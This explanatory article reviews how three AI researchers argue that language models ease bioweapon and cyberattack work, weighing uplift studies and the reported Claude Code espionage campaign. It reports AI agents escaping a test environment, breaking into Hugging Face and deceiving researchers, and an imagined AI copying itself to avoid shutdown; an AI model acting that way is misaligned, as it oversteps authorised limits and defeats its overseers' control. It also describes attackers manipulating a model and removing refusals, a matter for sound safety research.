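# How Bengio, Hinton and Hendrycks argue that AI makes bioweapons and cyberattacks easier

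## Who are the three, and what do they warn of?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Dan Hendrycks are AI researchers who have warned since 2023 that large language models make it easier to develop biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. A large language model is a computer program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, explain procedures and write software. The three researchers argue that a lack of training has held back most people who want to cause mass harm, and that a program that gives expert help on request can make up for it.

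All three also fear that AI systems will escape human control. They often raise both dangers in the same interview or paper, so it is easy to mistake a remark about one for a remark about the other.

### The three researchers

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, spent decades working on neural networks, the layered mathematical models that underlie today's AI and are loosely patterned on the brain. MIT Sloan credits him with fundamental research on back-propagation, a method by which a network learns from its errors. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He worked at Google from 2013 to 2023. Since leaving, he has seen his job as warning people about AI, and he was still doing so in September 2026, when he spoke at a closed briefing for US senators.

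Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large AI research institute in Quebec. By 2022 he had the highest h-index, a standard measure of citations, of any computer scientist. He made the case to lawmakers earlier and at greater length than the other two, in testimony to the US Senate.

Hendrycks, who has no prizes comparable to Hinton's or Bengio's, owes his standing in this debate to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit he directs. CAIS does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, and it collected the signatures for the best-known public warning about AI. Hendrycks was also lead author of a long paper that covers the weapons argument in more detail than anything Hinton or Bengio said that year.

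### Misuse, loss of control and uplift

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that its developers and users cannot stop from pursuing goals they did not intend. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes Hinton on the "big distinction" between bad actors misusing AI and AI itself becoming a bad actor. Hinton said misuse was already happening with fake videos and cyberattacks, and might happen very soon with viruses.

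In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton separated the risks by time. He said the short-term risks come mainly from misuse, with people still in charge, while the longer-term risk is that AI systems take over. He uses "misuse" more loosely than the definition above, because he includes job losses and a widening gap between rich and poor, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

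Bengio and Hendrycks divide the risks into more categories. Bengio separates deliberate harm from accidental harm, such as a loan algorithm that discriminates, and from loss of control. Hendrycks's paper has four categories: "malicious use", "rogue AIs", the pressures of an AI race, and accidents inside organisations. The schemes all separate a person who asks a model for help with an attack from a model that attacks on its own initiative, which is the distinction that matters for weapons.

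Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions, such as running software, over many steps with little human direction, and someone could release a destructive one on purpose. Hendrycks's paper classifies this as malicious use. Releasing the agent is misuse, but anything it then does against its owner's wishes is loss of control. Misuse and loss of control can also involve the same weapons. Bengio has asked whether a superhuman AI could design a bioweapon for a terrorist, and also whether it could design one by itself.

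Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine. A model that repeats a textbook to someone who owns it gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that attacks of this kind were possible before AI, but argued that AI makes them easier and partly automates them.

### The warnings of 2023

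Hinton told the New York Times on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google and was worried about what AI could do in the wrong hands. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported that he had resigned to discuss the dangers freely. But Hinton later told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his exit to suit the interview.

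Hinton did not focus on weapons that week. He said it was hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reports that, when asked to elaborate, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals and the robots decide that they need more power. This is an odd answer to a question about misuse, because it is mostly about loss of control. He did mention misuse by people to MIT Technology Review, but his examples were political. They were manipulating elections and instigating violence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*.

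Two and a half years later Hinton told Zhao that misuse was the more urgent risk, but that he had mainly wanted to warn of superintelligent AI taking control, because people did not seem to understand that danger very well. Anyone who cites his departure from Google as a warning about bioweapons is therefore reading later remarks back into it. In the Nobel interview of December 2024, for example, he said that designing viruses like Covid would soon be relatively easy, and that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos".

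All three men signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published on 30 May 2023. They called on the world to treat extinction by AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

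The signatories mentioned pandemics only as a comparison, to show how serious they considered the risk of extinction. They did not claim that AI would cause a pandemic or that anyone would use AI to make a weapon, and they did not say how extinction might happen. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, Hendrycks listed malicious use among the "immediate AI risks" and spoke separately of the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence. The statement is good evidence that many prominent people took extinction seriously in 2023, but it doesn't show what they thought about uplift.

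The following month, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) made the weapons argument in full in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Their chapter on malicious use opens with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack shows that a few people do want mass death for its own sake. The paper then argues that AI could give such people the means to cause it, with bioterrorism as the main example.

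Bengio testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) puts the use of AI as "an intentionally harmful tool" first among the scenarios that worried him, with bioweapons, chemical weapons and computer viruses as examples. He also proposed four factors that governments could act on to reduce the danger. Bengio links to the *Overview* and thanks Hendrycks for his feedback, so their agreement should count for rather less than if they had formed their opinions separately.

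A week later, Bengio (2023) put dates on the warning in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, written for a 3 August meeting of a working group that advises the US government on AI. He expected direct threats from misuse within one to three years, or between August 2024 and August 2026. Loss of control might come in as little as five years, he wrote, "with great uncertainty". The misuse forecast is hard to check because he described the targets as the democratic process and national security, without singling out biological or computer attacks. He also did not say whether a "threat" required an actual attack or only the ability to mount one.

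### The argument they share

The reasoning lies scattered across these documents, and no single passage has all of it. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. **A model's competence can serve any goal.** This is Bengio's premise.
2. **The model's help replaces expertise that used to be scarce.** Bengio and Hendrycks both supply this.
3. **More people can therefore attempt an attack.** This also comes from both of them.
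4. **One success can be enough.** This is Hendrycks's premise, and Hinton's remark about one crazy person makes the same point.
5. **Models keep improving.** All three say so.

Bengio compared AI to a contract between two companies to explain how competence is separate from goals. The contract sets out what Company A wants, and Company B's skill, which does not depend on what the contract says, determines how well it gets done. Similarly, he argued, a user can replace a harmless instruction, such as summarising a report, with a malicious one, such as writing disinformation, and the system will apply the same ability. Hinton said much the same in September 2026, when he described the main concern of current systems as "to achieve whatever goal you give them" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

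Developers add safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. But Bengio said non-experts had already coaxed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, into giving dangerous advice. Hinton is concerned about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can retrain these models to stop refusing harmful requests, and Hinton called releasing them "crazy".

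The step from competence to scarce expertise is the most open to dispute. Bengio told the Senate that AI was likely to "lower the barrier to entry" for dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. That barrier includes the skill, knowledge, money and materials a person needs to attempt an attack. A language model supplies knowledge most directly. It is less clear how far it can supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, and it cannot supply a laboratory. If most attackers are stopped by a lack of practical skill or a laboratory, a model could provide everything in the literature and still add few people to the number who could succeed. Experiments try to test this by measuring uplift.

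When a single successful attack is dangerous, the risk grows with the number of people capable of one. If N people can carry out an attack, and each does so in a given year with a small probability p, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p as long as the result is small. In an invented example where each person has a one-in-100,000 chance of attacking in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 percent with 1,000 capable people and 63 percent with 100,000.

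Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the risk of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to cause one. That is true only if the average chance that one of these people causes a pandemic stays the same as their number grows. The chance could fall, because a novice with a chatbot will probably fail more often than a trained scientist. It could also rise, because years of training and professional vetting may screen out some of the people most inclined to do harm, and a chatbot does no such screening.

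The claim that one success is enough rests on what the *Overview* calls unilateral actors. When many people hold a dangerous capability, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation", even if everyone else shows restraint. The *Overview* applies this to reckless people as well as malicious ones. If several research groups could each publish a risky model and only one thinks the benefits outweigh the dangers, that group decides the outcome for all. The argument is strongest for harms that spread by themselves, such as a contagious disease, and weaker for an attack on a single company's computers, which may be damaging without being catastrophic.

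The argument assumes that AI will keep improving, so it is a claim about a trend rather than any particular model. Hinton told the BBC in May 2023 that GPT-4 already knew far more than any person but reasoned less well, and that he expected it to get better "quite fast". In late 2025 he told Zhao that GPT-5 had disappointed him, though he expected much more progress to come. A test that finds no uplift from one year's model therefore does not refute the three. But they need to say what evidence would, because the assumption of continued improvement does not on its own give a date by which the danger should have appeared.

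### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

The number people most often attach to these warnings is Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Reports differ slightly on what the estimate covers. Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that Hinton told CBS in April 2025 this was the chance of AI systems taking over, while Rogelberg gives it as the chance of human extinction once superintelligence exists. Neither version is the chance that a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a weapon, and even an attack that killed a million people would fall outside the estimate.

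The confusion is understandable because Hinton mentions the same weapons in both contexts. When he discussed extinction on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he named possible routes ranging from cyberattacks to a lethal virus developed by AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. He said that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody knows how to calculate it.

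He called his estimate of 10 to 20 percent a "wild guess" on CBS, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In 2024 he said on video that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, and that the 10 to 20 percent range took into account the lower estimates of people he knew. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, agrees that any figure is a wild guess but thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

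Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10 percent figure in September 2026 as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That is a fair argument for taking precautions under uncertainty, but it is not evidence for the 10 percent figure.

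## Does AI help people make biological weapons?

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most detailed argument that AI will help people make biological weapons. They wrote in 2023 that only a handful of top scientists could synthesise a new virus a few decades earlier, and cited an estimate that 30,000 people now had the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens. They thought this number could grow fast, partly because the price of custom-made DNA was halving about every 15 months. They treated the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people able to create one, so if AI assistants gave the skills to "orders of magnitude more people" (each order is a factor of ten), the risk would rise by the same factor.

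Bengio made much the same claim to the Senate but didn't give a number. He said AI would put such capabilities within reach of "a much broader swath of non-experts and malicious actors". Hinton assumed the claim was true in his later remark about one crazy person and a designed virus.

### What the headcount assumes

Suppose, to use an invented rate, that each person able to carry out a biological attack has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk of at least one attack is then about 0.3 percent with 30,000 such people, 3 percent with 300,000, and 26 percent with 3 million.

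The calculation assumes that newcomers match the existing experts in skill, materials and intent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If 3 million people have a chatbot with all the relevant knowledge, but only one newcomer in 1,000 can do the laboratory work and get the materials, there are about 33,000 capable people, including the existing experts. The risk is then 0.33 percent, hardly more than before. If AI instead adds only 270,000 people, all fully capable but ten times as likely to attack as scientists with years in the profession, the risk is about 24 percent instead of 3 percent.

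Researchers can test how many newcomers could do the work. They can't run a trial on how many would want to.

Forecasters expect the risk to rise by less than the uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since human-caused outbreaks include those from laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices using chatbots.

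### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Bengio told senators that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on pathogens. His evidence came from *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023), which describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and given advice on producing them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

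The exercise could not show whether the chatbots helped the students more than the internet alone would have. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise had three groups of three or four students, and that no group worked without a chatbot. The students also never tried the advice in a laboratory.

Two studies in 2024 added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. RAND, an American policy research organisation, recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and of language models. It randomly assigned groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, had them plan an attack, and scored the plans. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the average accuracy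 of answers was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes OpenAI's result as a mild uplift at most.

A small study can easily miss a modest effect, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is none. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Still, Peppin and colleagues were right to say in December 2024 that the published evidence did not support the popular fears, though GPT-4, the model in OpenAI's study, was by then well over a year old.

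### Models overtake virologists on a written test

Hendrycks co-authored the Virology Capabilities Test, which pointed the other way. His Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025 with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions about things that go wrong in laboratory work. Many of the questions include images, and the designers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

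Virologists then answered questions from their own subfields that they had not written or reviewed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than 53 percent of the virologists. OpenAI's o3, released that month, scored at the 95th percentile.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, a developer's report from November 2026, describes the written test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material.

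The AI Frontiers article goes much further, saying that models of this kind "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude" because skills once limited to a few hundred top virologists are now available to hundreds of millions of people. This repeats the headcount argument, counting everyone who can open a chatbot as someone who can make a virus. At the invented rate above, 300 million capable people would carry out about 30 attacks a year, but nothing like that has happened. Either the true rate is far lower or, more plausibly, access to a chatbot doesn't make someone capable. The article acknowledges that no freely available model could yet create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

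The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, came closer to practical work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models are up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol, or written procedure, for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. That is a large uplift in writing a procedure rather than carrying it out. AISI has also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but we can't call that uplift unless we know how many would have succeeded without it.

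### Bengio's own report is more cautious than his testimony

Bengio chaired an international review of the evidence, published in February 2026 as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The review drew on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Hinton was a senior adviser and Hendrycks an informal reviewer.

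The report confirms that models can give detailed help with weapons development, including some of the practical knowledge that people usually gain only through lab work. It also says that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much this raises the risk, because equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still obstacles for novices. Researchers struggle to reduce this uncertainty because a realistic study could break the law or a weapons treaty, so they mostly test harmless stand-in tasks.

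OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had no definitive proof of danger but could not rule it out. These decisions show only that the companies' tests were inconclusive, though commentators often cite them as evidence that the models are dangerous. More worryingly, Anthropic reported that its models, without safeguards, helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon.

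Bengio and colleagues judged that models seemed to help substantially more than the internet did, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. They mentioned one study, partly funded by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, whose results had not yet been published. The results came out the same month.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.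 The virus they tried to produce was harmless. The AI group could use the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered, including o3, with the safety filters switched off.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

The results for individual tasks were more favorable to AI, with the AI group doing better on four of the five. The difference was clearest at growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean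 that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

So the trial can't rule out a doubling, but a tenfold gain for novices with mid-2025 models looks very unlikely. Its designers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, which left the trial with only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Five people finished without AI, which suggests that practical skill is less of an obstacle than sceptics suppose, but also that a determined beginner may not need a chatbot. However, Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials, and had split the work into separate and partly simplified tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that alone.

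### Why the test and the laboratory disagree

One of the trial's co-authors notes in a piece for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, that the participants had access to the same model that had beaten 94 percent of virologists on practical questions. But the model barely helped them finish.

Part of the explanation is that an expert writes the questions in a test, while a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the internet group. Some skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

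Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have improved the results much.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same generation on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did even better alone, which means that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Models from this period gave novices roughly a fourfold uplift on computer-based problems, compared with an uncertain 1.4-fold uplift in laboratory work.

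| Study | Models tested | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and others | Planning with a chatbot | No comparison group |
| RAND, 2024 | Not specified | Attack plans | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Questions on making a threat | Small gains, not significant |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | GPT-4o to o3 | Written laboratory problems | o3 beat about 94 percent of experts |
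| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Mid-2025 models | Biology on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Mid-2025 models | Hands-on laboratory work | No significant uplift in finishing |

### Is practical skill really a barrier?

Peppin and colleagues give the best version of the tacit-knowledge objection. They argue that information is only an early step between a bad intention and the release of a working weapon. An attacker still needs equipment, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory work, and a model that helps with one step may not help with the others. They cite the same figure of 30,000 capable people that Hendrycks uses to show how far the number could grow, but they take it as evidence of how high the barriers are.

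Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overrate tacit knowledge. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. His case shows that the barrier can be lower than experts think, though he worked with chemicals and not with living things. He also did it years before chatbots could have helped him, so his case doesn't show that AI lowers the barrier.

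Jia, Bostock, Mak and other laboratory scientists at SecureBio make a more direct challenge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to rely on inexperience for protection. Models can also coach people through such work, and Bengio and colleagues note that some can now troubleshoot in real time over video and audio, which is more like having a supervisor in the room than reading a manual.

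The strongest reply to the objection comes from the trial's own records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND and found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only problem. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date. But accuracy of advice is another kind of test score, and the trial is a good reason not to assume that better scores lead to completed lab work. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would tell us much more.

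In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports his warning alongside AISI's finding that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete one DNA design task from start to finish.

### Help for people who are already experts

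The headcount argument is about newcomers, but AI could also make existing experts more dangerous. In the worked example, doubling each expert's chance of a successful attack would double the risk to 0.6 percent, even if the number of experts stayed at 30,000.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which Bengio cited to the Senate, distinguishes language models from design tools trained on biological data. Language models could give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools could let skilled people make things that nobody can make today. The *Overview* also makes the second claim, but its main example is chemical. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxicity, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were computer designs, and nobody had shown that most of them would work or that anyone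 could make them.

Researchers have since gone beyond computer designs. Bengio and colleagues describe a team that used an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) sees such viruses as a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. But MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient.

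The misuse that companies have reported also involves trained people. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude model for worrying biological research. Lee (2026) reports in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* that some of them tried to evade the safeguards or hide the purpose of their work. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. All five cases involved people with expertise, but five cases from one company are limited evidence, and they don't prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon.

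## Does AI help people carry out cyberattacks?

Much of what held novices back in the biology trial doesn't apply to cyberattacks. An attack needs no laboratory or regulated materials, a language model can write the software, and an AI agent can run it. Evidence of real misuse is also stronger than in biology, although the best-documented case involves a state-backed group rather than novices.

### How each of the three came to the threat

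In his 2023 Senate testimony, Bengio warned of computer viruses that "could defeat our current cybersecurity defenses", but he cited no source for this. He also said that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let an intruder into a computer system. For that claim he cited a press report about ChatGPT writing malware (malicious software). Writing malware and finding vulnerabilities are different skills, so the report only weakly supports the claim.

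Bengio's remarks about agents have held up better. He pointed to AutoGPT, an early tool that let ChatGPT act on the internet without a human in the loop, and said that such tools greatly increased the potential for harm. He also raised a risk of loss of control, rather than misuse, when he asked whether a superhuman AI could break into other computers and copy itself onto them, making it harder to shut down.

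Hendrycks and colleagues agreed in the *Overview* that AI could enable more people to carry out cyberattacks. They discussed this in the chapter on the AI race, next to autonomous weapons, rather than in the chapter on malicious use, because they mainly had state attackers in mind. Their example is a Russian military unit's 2015 hack of the Ukrainian power grid, which left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. They thought physical damage on this scale took so much skill that perhaps only states could cause it.

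Their main fear was that cyberattacks would lead to war. States rarely attack each other's infrastructure because they expect retaliation. If AI helps attackers hide who they are, fear of retaliation deters them less, and a victim may strike back at the wrong country. Automation could increase the risk of war. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and some suggested it might one day retaliate without human involvement. If several countries had such systems, a false alarm could escalate into a war before anyone stepped in.

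The *Overview*'s argument about how many people could carry out an attack is central to its case on bioweapons but matters much less in its case on cyberattacks. The *Overview* argues that the danger of cyberattacks comes from a few governments that already have the skill to carry them out, and that AI gives these governments less reason to hold back.

Hinton told Rogelberg that AI-aided cyberattacks are already happening. An earlier version of Rogelberg's article ran in August 2025, three months before Anthropic published the case that Rogelberg now uses as an example.

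### Does the attacker have the advantage?

In August 2026 Hinton spoke at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton expected "lots of nasty cyberattacks", though he stressed that the future was very uncertain. Hinton acknowledged that defenders may have more resources than attackers, but said that "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time.

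Suppose a company stops 99 percent of attempted break-ins, and each attempt is independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If better defences stop 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But if AI also lets attackers make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the chance rises back to about 63 percent.

Hinton is right that a defender with a very good record can still lose. But this was just as true before AI, so it doesn't show that AI makes things worse. AI makes things worse only if it increases the number of attempts faster than it reduces the share that succeed.

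The asymmetry can also favor the defender. An intruder usually has to get through several stages, and the defender may only need to notice one of them. If an intrusion has five stages and the defender has a 30 percent chance of catching it at each, only about 17 percent of intrusions get to the end unnoticed. If the defender learns from a failed attempt and fixes the flaw, the next attempt is less likely to work, so attempts aren't independent.

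Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws before it releases a product, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. This is probably the best reply to Hinton, because it removes the flaws that attackers would use. But many customers are slow to install fixes, and a small hospital or a local water company may have nobody responsible for installing them. AI could therefore make well-run organisations safer and badly run ones less safe.

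Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether AI would help cyberattackers or defenders more. But they said that in bioterrorism the attacker has the advantage, because a disease can spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defence. A software company can send out a fix much faster than health authorities can vaccinate a population.

The threat Hinton describes is most worrying for systems that millions of people share, such as power grids and banks, because a single break-in could affect all of those people.

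### The Claude Code campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case of misuse. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and added measures to flag similar attacks.

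Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, while people supervised and stepped in at strategic points. Fortune (2025) reports that at its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

The 80 to 90 percent figure describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and the model, and is not a measure of uplift. If a model does 80 percent of a job, the attackers have a fifth as much left to do and could in principle attack five times as many targets, or ten times as many if it does 90 percent. These are upper limits, reached only if the model's work is as good as a person's and nothing else slows the group down.

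The estimate is also based on activity rather than results. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* quotes Anthropic as saying it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. By that measure, a model that made thousands of useless requests would also seem to be doing most of the work. To measure uplift, we would need to know how many of the 30 targets the same group could have broken into without Claude.

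The case is also weak evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for a cyberattack. A state-sponsored group presumably had trained hackers already, so Claude gave it speed and labour. That fits the concern about states in the *Overview* better than Bengio's concern about non-experts.

### What outside experts disputed

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces of an attack that other organisations can look for in their own systems.

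Beaumont's objection is the most useful one. Without the traces, outsiders couldn't check the story or find out whether the same group had attacked them. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 80 to 90 percent figure, but it doesn't show that the campaign was invented.

Others accepted that the attack had happened but doubted that AI had added much. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, did not believe the attackers had got models to do things nobody else could get them to do. Critics also pointed out that the group had relied on common open-source hacking tools, which defenders know well. In their experience, AI sped up some tasks, but agents couldn't yet complete a long series of steps without human input.

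When the US senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour. Anthropic does have an interest in how governments regulate AI, but it was also admitting that spies had used its own product, which it seems unlikely to have invented for publicity.

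Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found that experts disagreed mainly over how autonomous the operation had been. According to Fortune, Anthropic itself did not think a fully autonomous attack was realistic yet. Everyone was judging the models of 2025, and the doubts about what agents could do without human help were out of date within a year.

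Anthropic has reported many more cases since. It labelled the Chinese campaign GTG-1002, and a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists 37 such labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. These 37 can't all be counted as hacking campaigns, because Anthropic also described misuse in biology that month. The list may also be longer because Anthropic had become better at finding misuse.

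### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but nobody had authorised the break-in. According to Ma, Hinton noted that the agents had worked together and deceived the researchers about what they were doing.

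This attack is evidence of loss of control, not misuse, because no criminal directed it. It therefore doesn't belong in a count of what people have done with AI. But it is indirectly relevant to misuse because it shows what agents are capable of. If agents can break into a well-known technology company when nobody wants them to, someone who wanted to break in could presumably use similar agents to do it.

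That person would first need access to a model this capable. The Claude Code incident shows that the capability exists, but not that criminals have it. A developer's own service has safeguards and monitoring, which is how Anthropic caught the group. Open-weight models have no such monitoring, so the threat from criminals depends partly on how soon someone releases one that is equally good at hacking.

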